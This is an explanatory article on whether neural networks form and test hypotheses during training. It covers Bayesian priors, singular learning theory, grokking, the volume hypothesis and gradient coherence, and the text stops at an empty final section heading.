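# How neural networks form and test hypotheses during training and generalisation

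## What it means for a network to hold and test a hypothesis

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers using examples. Researchers often describe training in scientific terms, saying that the network forms a hypothesis about its examples, tests it, and drops it for a better one. This description has some appeal because the examples almost never determine what the network should output for a new input. Something else has to determine that output, and the result can look like a guess. It is harder to say whether anything inside the network deserves the words "hypothesis" and "test", partly because people use them to mean quite different things.

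A network's adjustable numbers are its *weights*. Each one sets how strongly one simple unit, a neuron, passes its output to another. Stein and Raidl explain in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) that the architecture (how many neurons there are and how they connect) defines a class of functions, one for every setting of the weights, and that training searches this class. A *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, guides the search.

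*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight *w*, the computer calculates a slope *g*, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and replaces *w* with *w* − ε*g*, where the small number ε sets the step size. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of all the others, so changing one weight affects how the others change next. *Weight decay* also moves every weight towards zero at each step, which penalises solutions that need large weights.

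The examples used to compute the slopes are the *training set*. Researchers hold back other examples, the *test set*, to see how the network does on inputs it wasn't trained on. New inputs from the same source as the training data are *in-distribution*. Inputs of a kind that the training data never contained are *out-of-distribution*.

A *candidate rule*, or hypothesis, is a mapping from inputs to outputs that fits some or all of the training data and makes predictions about new inputs. A *solution* is a setting of some or all of the weights that implements a candidate rule.

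### Four examples and sixteen rules

Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits, so there are eight of them, from 000 to 111. The training set holds only the four strings in which bits 1 and 2 agree, and the correct answer is bit 1. The network therefore sees 000 and 001 with the answer 0, and 110 and 111 with the answer 1. Here is what some rules that fit all four examples give on the other four strings:

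| Rule | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy bit 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy bit 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND (1 only if bits 1 and 2 are both 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR (1 if either of them is 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy bit 1 if bit 3 is 0, otherwise copy bit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lookup table of the four examples, 0 for anything missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lookup table gives the same answer as AND for every input, so the two are the same function. They differ only in how they compute the answer, which is why "rule" and "solution" are separate terms. A lookup table that returned 1 for missing entries would match OR instead.

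Four answers are still open, and each can be 0 or 1, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the examples. For the input 100, eight of them give 0 and eight give 1. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*: with *n* possible inputs, *k* possible answers and *m* examples, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and at any unseen input equally many of them give each answer. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses Boolean functions, like the 16 above, as a model system for studying generalisation. It notes that *n* input bits allow 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions, which is 256 for three bits and more than 10³⁸ for seven.

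Careful testing does not solve this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a learner that starts by giving every function equal probability and rules out those that the examples contradict. In the three-bit case, this eliminates 240 functions and leaves 16 that are equally probable. The learner therefore gives each possible answer for 100 an even chance, so it has not generalised. A learner that draws functions at random and keeps the first one that fits does no better. Experience of earlier problems cannot supply the missing preference from scratch either, because those problems are themselves a set of examples, and the same count applies to the next problem. A learner can beat chance on 100 only if it starts out favouring some rules over others.

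A single neuron, small enough to solve by hand, shows that such a preference can come from the starting weights and from weight decay, even when the training examples stay the same. Its output is *w*₁ times bit 1, plus *w*₂ times bit 2, plus *w*₃ times bit 3. It fits the four examples exactly whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 and *w*₃ = 0, which infinitely many settings satisfy. Its output on 100 is *w*₁, which could be anything. If all three weights start at zero, gradient descent changes *w*₁ and *w*₂ equally, because bits 1 and 2 never differ in training. The neuron ends at *w*₁ = *w*₂ = ½ and outputs ½ on 100, which favours neither bit. If it starts at *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = *w*₃ = 0, the loss is already zero, so the weights never change and the neuron keeps copying bit 1. Adding the usual form of weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, makes this second neuron drift towards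 the even split as well.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that when a network of realistic size has more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of those weights fit the training set but give different outputs on other inputs. The architecture, the optimiser, the scale of the starting weights and when training stops determine which setting the network learns.

An ordinary test set would not expose any of this. The four missing strings are out-of-distribution because bits 1 and 2 disagree in each of them. Test examples from the same source as the training set would contain only strings in which these bits agree, so all sixteen rules would score perfectly. The same thing happens in less contrived settings. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes many networks trained to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One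 rule checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets, and the other checks that the brackets nest properly. The training data contained no strings that separate the rules, such as ")(".

However, training data can carry information about an input it doesn't include. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict a row of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule, but never showed them the output for one entry of that rule. A wrong guess for the missing entry led to wrong predictions at later steps that the networks did see, and a two-layer network recovered the entry. So training data can constrain the answer for an unseen input weakly or, as with the string 100, not at all.

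### Three claims under one phrase

On the most modest reading, the network at any moment is a single hypothesis, the function fixed by its current weights. Gradient descent changes the weights and so moves this hypothesis through a space of functions. This reading follows almost directly from the definition of gradient descent, so it adds little to it. The update formula uses the slope at the current weights and keeps no list of alternatives, so a network can end on "copy bit 1" without ever having compared it with "copy bit 2".

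A stronger claim is that several partial solutions coexist in one set of weights and compete to determine the output. The single neuron with its even split is a small example. Half of its output copies bit 1 and the other half copies bit 2. The two halves agree on every training example but disagree on 100. Deleting either half lowers the output on 110 from 1 to ½, so neither fits the data alone. In larger networks, the competing solutions are usually a *memorising solution*, which stores each training answer separately and fails on unseen inputs, and a *generalising solution*, which computes answers by a rule that also holds on unseen inputs.

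Neel Nanda, a researcher who reverse-engineers trained networks, gives such an account in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). He says that memorising and generalising solutions form side by side in small networks and compete for resources. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) found that most of the weights of one tiny network shifted smoothly from the memorising solution to the generalising one while its test accuracy jumped. Unlike the modest reading, the claim that two solutions compete could be false of any given network. Since anyone can split a sum into two parts and call them rivals, it takes evidence from the weights to show that the network really has those parts.

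The third claim is about networks that have finished training. A language model can adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. A model shown the four three-bit examples as text and then asked about 100 has to answer using what it learned in earlier training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes this kind of behaviour as a blend of two predictors, one that memorises and one that generalises. Each is weighted by its *posterior*, the weight a rule deserves given its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. The same framework also describes the earlier training, as a gradual shift of preference between the two predictors.

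Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. A network could carefully evaluate rules from its prompt even if the training process that produced this ability never evaluated anything.

### What literal hypothesis testing would require

We can compare neural networks with a simple philosophical account of hypothesis testing. In *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, Deigan (2021) describes it as standard inductive inference, in which a learner begins with some candidate hypotheses, checks how well each conforms to experience, then eliminates the failures or shifts belief among the candidates. Taken literally, this requires candidates that exist before the learner adopts one, evidence for grading them, and the rejection of the losers, which must either disappear or lose their influence on the answer.

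The existence requirement is the easiest to meet by accident. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, separates the latent hypothesis space, which is everything a learner can represent, from the explicit one, which contains the hypotheses it is actually considering. Perfors compares the latent space to a typewriter, which can produce any English document, though only the few already typed can be read or edited. In the same way, all sixteen rules may be latent in a network's architecture before training starts, but that doesn't show that the network tests any of them. To meet the requirement, the network must contain an identifiable structure that already computes the rule, at least in part, before its answers follow the rule.

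The structure need not predate training, though, since a candidate that turns up by luck halfway through would also satisfy the requirement. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept by testing hypotheses about it, because forming the hypothesis already requires the concept. Deigan replies that a learner may find a candidate by random sampling without already having the ability to produce it, just as a hopeless golfer may hit a hole-in-one.

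Evidence can separate rules only where they disagree about it. The four three-bit examples rule out 240 functions but cannot distinguish among those that remain. The network's answer for the input 100 therefore depends on a preference, perhaps for small weights or simple rules. Such a preference is compatible with hypothesis testing (in Bayesian accounts it is the prior), but it is not a test. It is also somewhat unclear what gradient descent evaluates. It measures the loss of the current function and the slope around it, which could fairly be called a comparison with that function's immediate neighbours, but it does not evaluate a distant alternative as a whole.

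It is hard to show that a network has rejected a hypothesis. A rule that no longer affects the network's answers on a test set may still be present in the weights, outweighed by other rules, and may affect the answers again on new kinds of input.

A learner can test hypotheses while holding only one at a time. In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) studied adults and preschool children working out how coloured blocks light one another up, a problem that also has sixteen possible answers. Their behaviour fitted a procedure in which a person keeps one hypothesis until the evidence goes against it, then draws another, with more probable hypotheses more likely to be drawn. The paper proves that across many people following this procedure, the share holding each hypothesis matches its posterior probability, although no single person computes that probability. So even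 if a thousand trained networks divide among the candidate rules as Bayesian weighing predicts, any one of them may not have weighed the rules against each other.

Behaviour over time can mislead in a similar way. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught people and small networks to label eight kinds of bug that differed in three two-valued features, equivalent to the eight three-bit strings. One feature gave the right label for six bugs and the wrong label for the other two, the exceptions. When the exceptions were mixed in from the start, people labelled 44% of them correctly in the first block of trials. This is below chance, as one would expect if they were applying the one-feature rule. Many people got the exceptions right later. The networks went through a similar sequence, though only gradient descent changed their weights.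 A process with no explicit list of hypotheses can therefore adopt a simple rule and replace it with a better one when it fails, which looks like hypothesis testing from outside.

### The first observation of grokking

Much of the interest in these questions goes back to an accident at OpenAI. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, with about 400,000 weights each, to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap round at 97 like the hours on a clock. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that it was a quantity, and half of the table served as training data. The network got nearly all of its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and reached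 near-perfect accuracy there at close to a million. According to Quanta Magazine, the team discovered the effect because someone went on vacation and forgot to stop a run. They called it *grokking*, and the word now refers to any rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Networks took longer to generalise when they had less data. On one task, when they had 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data increased the median time by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments, although the best-known run used none. On the table for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks only memorised their training examples, even with 95% of the table to learn from.

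A long plateau followed by sudden success looks like a learner abandoning one hypothesis for another, and researchers have investigated that impression in several ways. Some mathematical theories treat training as weighing rules by fit and simplicity, while others follow gradient descent to see which rule it favours. These theories are exact for idealised learners but leave open how closely real networks resemble them. Analysing the internals of small networks gives the most direct evidence on whether a candidate rule exists before the network adopts it. Grokking experiments vary the data and the weight decay to see what determines whether a network memorises or generalises. Training many networks on the same ambiguous data shows how often they learn each rule, but not how they come to learn it. Studies of prompts, where the weights stay fixed, address the third claim. Studies of people learning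 the same rules allow comparison with learners who can at least report a hypothesis. It is still an open question whether any of these findings hold at the scale of large language models.

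## Theories that treat training as weighing rules by fit and simplicity

A learner that starts with every function equally probable does no better than chance on the string 100. Bayesian theories of deep learning avoid this by taking the starting probabilities from the network itself. Suppose we draw all the weights at random, as a training run does before its first step, and record which function the network computes. If we repeat this many times, each function *f* turns up in some share of the draws. That share is its *prior* probability, P(*f*). Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, put this prior into Bayes' rule:

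P(*f* | *S*) = P(*S* | *f*) × P(*f*) / P(*S*)

Here *S* is the training set. P(*S* | *f*) is 1 if *f* gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. P(*S*) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The examples eliminate some functions, and the rest keep the same probabilities relative to each other. In principle, anyone could sample from this posterior by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit.

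A single neuron with whole-number weights is small enough to count by hand. Let it output 1 when *w*₁ × bit 1 + *w*₂ × bit 2 + *w*₃ × bit 3 is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Let each weight be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Of the 125 possible settings, 19 fit the four three-bit training examples, and they divide among the rules like this:

| Rule | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | Settings | Posterior |
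|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of bits 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 26% |
| Copy bit 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 21% |
| Copy bit 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21% |
| OR if bit 3 is 0, otherwise AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 21% |
| OR, except that 101 gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| OR, except that 011 gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| The ten other rules, including AND | | | | | 0 | 0% |

A neuron drawn from this posterior outputs 1 for the string 100 with probability 15/19, or 79%, although the training examples contain no information about that string. The higher probability of 1 comes from the architecture and the range of the weights.

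### Why random weights favour simple functions

In larger networks the shares differ far more, because huge numbers of weight settings compute the same function. A rule that depends on only a few weights leaves the others free to vary. As a rough illustration, suppose a random draw has a one in ten chance of giving each weight the rule depends on a suitable value. A rule that depends on 5 weights then has a share of 10⁻⁵, and one that depends on 40 has a share of 10⁻⁴⁰.

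*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that a function's prior probability falls roughly exponentially as its shortest description gets longer. This tendency, the architecture's *simplicity bias*, depends on how people choose the network's starting weights. Some choices make the resulting random functions chaotic, which weakens the bias and harms generalisation.

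Real training may not follow this posterior, since it doesn't draw weights at random until some fit the data. Most training uses *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which computes each slope from a small random batch of examples. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) compared two variants of SGD with approximate Bayesian sampling on Boolean functions, and found that SGD reached a given function about as often as the sampling did.

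In a much larger comparison, Mingard and colleagues trained a network a million times, from different random starting weights, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run used the same 10,000 images and stopped as soon as the network got all of them right. They identified the function each run had learned by its answers on 100 test images. Out of about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the runs and 90% of the Bayesian posterior. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The two distributions also agreed fairly well for film reviews, radar data and pictures of clothing, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the bias towards functions that generalise is present before training starts, and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller effect.

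The study's main weakness is that it approximated the trained network's posterior with a Gaussian process instead of sampling it. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that matches a random network exactly only when the network's layers are infinitely wide. The test images also came from the same distribution as the training images, so the results could not distinguish between rules that disagree only on other kinds of image.

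### Free energy and sudden changes of rule

Bayes' rule in this form treats a rule as either right or wrong on the examples. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over some twenty years, extends the weighing to solutions that fit the data to different degrees. It divides the space of weight settings into regions and gives each region a *free energy*, *F*, which is minus the natural logarithm of its prior probability after weighting each setting by how well it fits. A lower free energy means more posterior probability. If one region's free energy is lower by 1, that region is *e* ≈ 2.7 times as probable. For large amounts of data,

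*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* ln *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples.

In the first term, *L* is the average loss per example for the best weights in the region. Every new example adds another *L*, so the penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to the number of examples.

The second term comes from volume. Suppose the share of weight settings whose loss is within *c* of the region's best shrinks like *c* to the power *λ* as *c* gets small. With *n* examples, settings that are worse than the best by much more than 1/*n* per example lose nearly all their probability. The remaining share is about (1/*n*)^*λ*, and its negative logarithm is *λ* ln *n*. The number *λ*, called the *learning coefficient*, measures how precisely the data must determine the weights.

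Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gives Filan a simple example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near its minimum is a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten weights, *λ* is 10/2 = 5. If the loss depends on only eight of the weights, the other two can vary freely and *λ* is 4. Classical statistics assumes that every weight matters, which makes *λ* half the number of weights. In neural networks, curves or surfaces of weight settings can compute the same function, and *λ* is then smaller. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with the loss *a*²*b*², which is zero whenever either *a* or *b* is zero. The minima form a cross instead of a single point, and *λ* is ½ even though there are two weights. Such crossings are the singularities that give the theory its name.

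*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives a fuller formula that adds the term −(*m* − 1) ln ln *n*, where *m* depends on how the flat directions cross. This term grows extremely slowly. Other terms stay roughly constant as *n* grows, including one for the region's prior probability.

Now compare two invented solutions. The simple one has a loss of 0.10 and *λ* = 5, and the complex one has a loss of 0.08 and *λ* = 40. Ignoring the smaller terms, their free energies are:

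| Examples | Simple: 0.10*n* + 5 ln *n* | Complex: 0.08*n* + 40 ln *n* | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 356.3 | Overwhelmingly simple |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,168.4 | Overwhelmingly simple |
| 16,000 | 1,648.4 | 1,667.2 | 150 million to 1 for simple |
| 17,000 | 1,748.7 | 1,749.6 | 2.5 to 1 for simple |
| 18,000 | 1,849.0 | 1,831.9 | 26 million to 1 for complex |

The two free energies are equal when 0.02*n* = 35 ln *n*, at about *n* = 17,050. Each quantity in the formula changes smoothly, but the odds reverse almost completely between 16,000 and 18,000 examples. A gradual build-up of evidence can therefore produce what looks like a sudden switch from one solution to the other. The crossing point is less certain than this calculation suggests, because it also depends on the constant terms. If these favoured one solution by 10, the crossing point would move by about 560 examples,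 and Murfet says that such terms were large enough to matter in experiments his group ran.

When two solutions have the same loss, the first term cancels and the posterior favours the one with the smaller *λ*. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for the simpler of two algorithms that perform equally well. *λ* also affects generalisation. For a Bayesian learner, the expected error on new data exceeds its minimum by about *λ*/*n*. With 10,000 examples, this excess is about 0.0005 for *λ* = 5 and 0.004 for *λ* = 40.

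In the table, *n* is the number of training examples, which stays fixed during a grokking run while the network's behaviour changes, so the table alone does not explain grokking. Applying the theory to grokking requires assuming that a network passes through solutions during training in roughly the order a Bayesian learner would as data arrived. Murfet says that nobody has justified this step rigorously. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to the stages seen in SGD training.

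Researchers can still estimate *λ* in trained networks. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats each checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, as the centre of its own small Bayesian model. A sampling procedure explores nearby weights, with a penalty for moving too far away, and the losses it finds reveal the local geometry. According to Murfet, such estimates are accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights with no nonlinear parts, for which mathematicians know the true value of *λ*. His group also used them on a language model with about three million weights and found four or five stages of training, most of them hard to see in the loss alone. Nobody knows the true values of *λ* for language models, and Murfet trusts changes in the estimates more than the estimates themselves.

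### Testing the volume hypothesis

If simple functions take up more of weight space and also generalise better, networks may generalise mainly because generalising solutions are easier to find. Researchers call this the *volume hypothesis*. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish two versions of it in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. The strong version, which they think is probably false for real networks, is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The weaker version is only about the choice between separate low-loss regions, where the probability that training reaches a region is proportional to the region's prior volume.

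Their experiment measures the volume of the region around a trained network's weights where its outputs stay nearly the same. Starting from those weights, they move in a random direction until the outputs have changed by a fixed small amount, record the distance, and repeat for many directions. They then calculate the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in this region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is 1 in 10 to the power 360 million.

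To compare good and bad generalisation, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. One of them, the "poisoned" network, had an extra term in its loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. It still fitted its training data but did worse on new images, and it ended in a smaller volume than the normal network. Its volume was the larger of the two for much of training, then dropped below the other's at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on ordinary held-out images and on the separate "poison" images also diverged sharply. The volume hypothesis predicts a smaller final volume for the network that generalises worse, as happened here, but the evidence is limited. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and the size of the region where a run ends is not the same as the chance that training leads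 there.

Pakman and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by asking how well a typical random network generalises when it fits the training data. Earlier studies had given conflicting answers. Peleg and Hein drew random networks until one fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that these networks generalised worse than ones trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues used far more data and found that typical low-loss networks often generalised at least as well as trained ones.

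Drawing networks at random becomes hopeless as the training set grows, so Pakman and colleagues used a method from statistical physics. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and took a random walk through the possible networks, flipping a few weights at a time. The walk keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and it favours moves towards the rarer combinations. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimate is complete. These are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits:

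| Training examples | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap shrank with more data in most of their comparisons. With 30 examples, gradient descent found networks much better than a typical one that fits the training data, so volume cannot be the whole explanation. The smaller gap with more data is consistent with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images, and it reconciles the two earlier results. However, the gap remained at 600 examples, and Pakman and colleagues note that two-valued weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks. They also object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data, so they regard its large volume as a consequence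 of simplicity bias.

Grokking is a harder test, because the network spends a long time on solutions that do not generalise. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, trained a one-layer transformer on *x*² + *y* modulo 67. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had estimated that generalising solutions to this kind of task fill much more of weight space than memorising ones, with no barrier of higher loss between them. Even so, networks trained with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent with weight decay, took about 3,000 passes through the data to generalise. Once they had memorised the training examples, their weights slowed almost to a stop and moved in a nearly straight line. The researchers compare this to molten glass that cools and sets before its atoms can settle.

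Whenever the path became too straight, they then swapped the values of randomly chosen pairs of weights within a layer, about one pair for every hundred weights. They undid any swap that raised the training loss above its level at the start of training. The networks generalised after about 650 passes, even though the swaps might be expected to destroy what they had learned. A swap leaves the overall size of the weights unchanged, so it does not work by shrinking them directly, as weight decay does. Adding large random noise also sped up generalisation.

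If the earlier volume estimates are right, this result is evidence against any version of the hypothesis in which volume alone determines what a network has learned at a given moment. The generalising solutions were reachable and more numerous, yet AdamW stayed among the memorising ones for thousands of passes through the training data. Chan and colleagues tested only modular arithmetic, so it isn't clear how often this happens elsewhere.

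### Deep learning as program synthesis

Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that the simple solutions are programs. They see deep learning as a form of *program synthesis*, a search for a short program that explains the data. They use "program" to mean a computation built from small reusable steps, each of which handles only a few inputs.

The ideal version of such a search is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives every possible computer program of *k* bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so a program that is ten bits shorter starts with 1,024 times the weight. It discards programs that contradict the data and predicts what comes next by averaging the predictions of the rest according to their weights. Over any sequence of data, its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the predictor's complexity.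 No computer can carry it out exactly, and even approximations take exponentially long. The program-synthesis view is that gradient descent reaches similar results with much less computation.

This would explain why the same network can generalise on real photographs but also memorise photographs with random labels. A short program can capture the regularities behind real labels, but random labels can only be reproduced by listing them. Some direct evidence also comes from the image classifier InceptionV1, where researchers traced the connections into a neuron that responds to dogs' heads and found that it combines the outputs of neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Small networks that learn modular addition contain an even clearer algorithm.

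One objection is that these cases are rare. Most networks look disordered inside, with single neurons responding to several unrelated things, and nobody has extracted a complete program from a large one. Defenders cite a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early video games. They recorded the activity of its transistors and disabled them to see which games failed, but this did not reveal how the chip works. The chip runs programs, but they are not organised transistor by transistor. Individual neurons might likewise be the wrong level at which to study a network.

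This reply shows that disorder is compatible with a hidden program, but it gives no reason to think there is one. We know the chip runs programs because people designed it to, and nobody has such independent knowledge of a trained network. The view also lacks a definition of when two networks run the same program. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so a network that runs one program can change gradually into a network that runs another without crossing any obvious boundary. Singular learning theory may help here. A network with a neuron that never fires behaves like a smaller network, and some of its weights are free to vary, which lowers *λ*. A link between simpler mechanisms and larger volumes is therefore at least plausible, though there is no general theory of programs in networks yet.

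### One path through weight space

The main objection to all of these theories is that gradient descent follows the slope from a single starting point rather than sampling weight space. It never visits most of weight space, so it cannot measure how much of that space each rule takes up.

Part of the answer is that each run starts from randomly drawn weights. In their comparison, Mingard and colleagues define the probability that SGD learns a function as the share of starting weights from which training leads to it. Training may also reach a rule from more starting points if that rule fills more of weight space. Many runs together would then resemble a Bayesian posterior even though each run follows a single path, as with the people solving the block puzzle.

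Noise could supply some of the missing sampling within a run. *Langevin dynamics* adds a random push of a carefully chosen size to each gradient step. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that sampling of this kind lands in each valley of the loss in proportion to the total posterior probability inside it, so it lands in a broad valley more often than in a narrow one of the same depth. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies the case where whole surfaces of weights fit perfectly. The noise pulls the weights along these surfaces towards points with more free directions, and the pull becomes extremely strong close to those points. So a single noisy path can drift towards simpler solutions without comparing them with alternatives.

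Ordinary training meets these conditions only loosely. Scherlis and Belrose note that Langevin dynamics takes unrealistically long to reach the posterior. They also show that plain gradient descent gives the wrong distribution even inside one bowl-shaped valley. Along a direction with curvature *h*, the spread between runs shrinks over time *t* like *e*^(−*ht*), while the posterior's spread stays fixed, in proportion to 1/√*h*. The runs therefore bunch together far too quickly in steep directions. The networks studied by Chan and colleagues barely moved, so they were plainly not sampling on any useful timescale.

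The Bayesian theories are most convincing as predictions of how often networks will learn each rule across many training runs, at least when data are plentiful. They are much weaker as explanations of what happens within a single run. The researcher calculates a posterior over many possible rules, but the theories don't require the network to contain any rule except the one its current weights compute. Which rule a particular run reaches, and how long it takes, also depends on the gradients during training.

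## Theories of how gradient descent favours one candidate over another

Gradient descent never compares two rules directly, so anything in training that works like a test must come from how it averages the slopes from individual examples. This could plausibly happen in two ways. First, examples that support the same *feature* (any property of the input that helps predict the answer) push the weights in the same direction. Second, once one feature has accounted for the error, little slope remains to strengthen other features.

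### Examples that push the same way

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed the first effect as an explanation of why networks generalise at all. An example's *gradient* is the list of its slopes, one per weight. Suppose a network can improve its answer to example *a* by changing either of two separate groups of weights. The same is true of example *b*, and one of the groups is common to both examples. When the gradients are added, the shared group receives a contribution from both examples and each of the other groups from only one, so the shared weights move twice as far. If a thousand examples shared them, they would move a thousand times as far. Memorising an example relies on changes that help only that example, so a memorising solution should grow more slowly than a rule that many examples support.

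By the same reasoning, the loss should fall faster when the examples' gradients agree. A small step lowers the loss by an amount roughly proportional to the squared length of the total gradient. For *m* examples with equally long gradients, that squared length is proportional to *m* if the gradients are unrelated and to *m*² if they all agree. With 1,000 examples, the loss therefore falls about 1,000 times as fast when the gradients agree as when they are unrelated.

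Chatterjee tested this by shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of 60,000 handwritten digits. The network eventually fitted all the training labels in every case, but it took longer when more of them were wrong. It learned the correctly labelled images faster than the mislabelled ones. With a quarter or half of the labels shuffled, the correctly labelled images contributed most of the early fall in the loss, and the mislabelled ones contributed most of the later fall, once the network had fitted the rest. This would explain why stopping training early often helps.

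The evidence is indirect because the similarity between examples depends on the current weights, which change during training. Chatterjee describes one comparison of the gradients themselves as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so". Later work tried to suppress slopes supported by only a few examples. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) considers replacing the total slope for each weight with the median across examples. If only one example has a feature, the median slope for that feature is zero and the network never learns it. In an idealised dataset, using the median completely closes the gap between training and test performance. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) reports that practical optimisers based on this idea greatly reduced the gap even when many labels were wrong. Still, *Towards understanding deep learning with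 the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski as concluding from further measurements that the connection between aligned gradients and generalisation "is complicated".

When every example supports several rules, such as "copy bit 1" and "copy bit 2", agreement between examples does not favour one rule over another. The outcome then depends on the strength of each feature's signal and on the initial weights.

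### Two features that both predict the answer

Suppose the target is always 1 and every training example contains two features, either of which could produce that output alone. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be their contributions to the output, so the remaining error is 1 − *u*₁ − *u*₂. The first feature has strength *s*₁ = 2, perhaps because its signal in the input is larger, and the second has strength *s*₂ = 1.

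If a feature's signal passes through two weights in a row, its contribution is their product. The slope for each weight is then proportional to the other weight, so a contribution that is already large grows faster. A simple equation for this multiplicative growth is

d*u*ᵢ/d*t* = *s*ᵢ · *u*ᵢ · (1 − *u*₁ − *u*₂)

If each feature has only one weight, the factor *u*ᵢ disappears and growth is additive. These are the final contributions:

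| Growth | Both contributions start at | Strong feature | Weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| Multiplicative | 0.01 | 90% | 10% |
| Multiplicative | 0.001 | 97% | 3% |
| Additive | 0 | 67% | 33% |

Under multiplicative growth, the strong feature's percentage growth rate is always twice the weak one's. By the time the weak feature has grown *k*-fold, the strong one has grown *k*²-fold. If both start at 0.01, the weak feature grows about 9.5-fold and the strong one about 90-fold before they add up to 1 and growth stops. With smaller starting values, the strong feature gets further ahead.

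All four networks fit the training data perfectly, but their outputs differ on a new input that contains only the weak feature. The additive network outputs 0.33 and the one that started at 0.001 outputs 0.03.

Additive growth is a small example of *lazy* training, in which the weights move so little that each one's effect on the output stays about the same. In *rich* training, the weights move enough to change the features the network computes, as happens under multiplicative growth from small values. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in their review, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its weights had to grow a great deal and clustered around the directions that the three neurons used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights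 barely moved even though the loss fell. Lazy networks are much easier to analyse, but they don't learn new features, and theories based on them often overestimate how much data real networks need.

### When one feature removes the error

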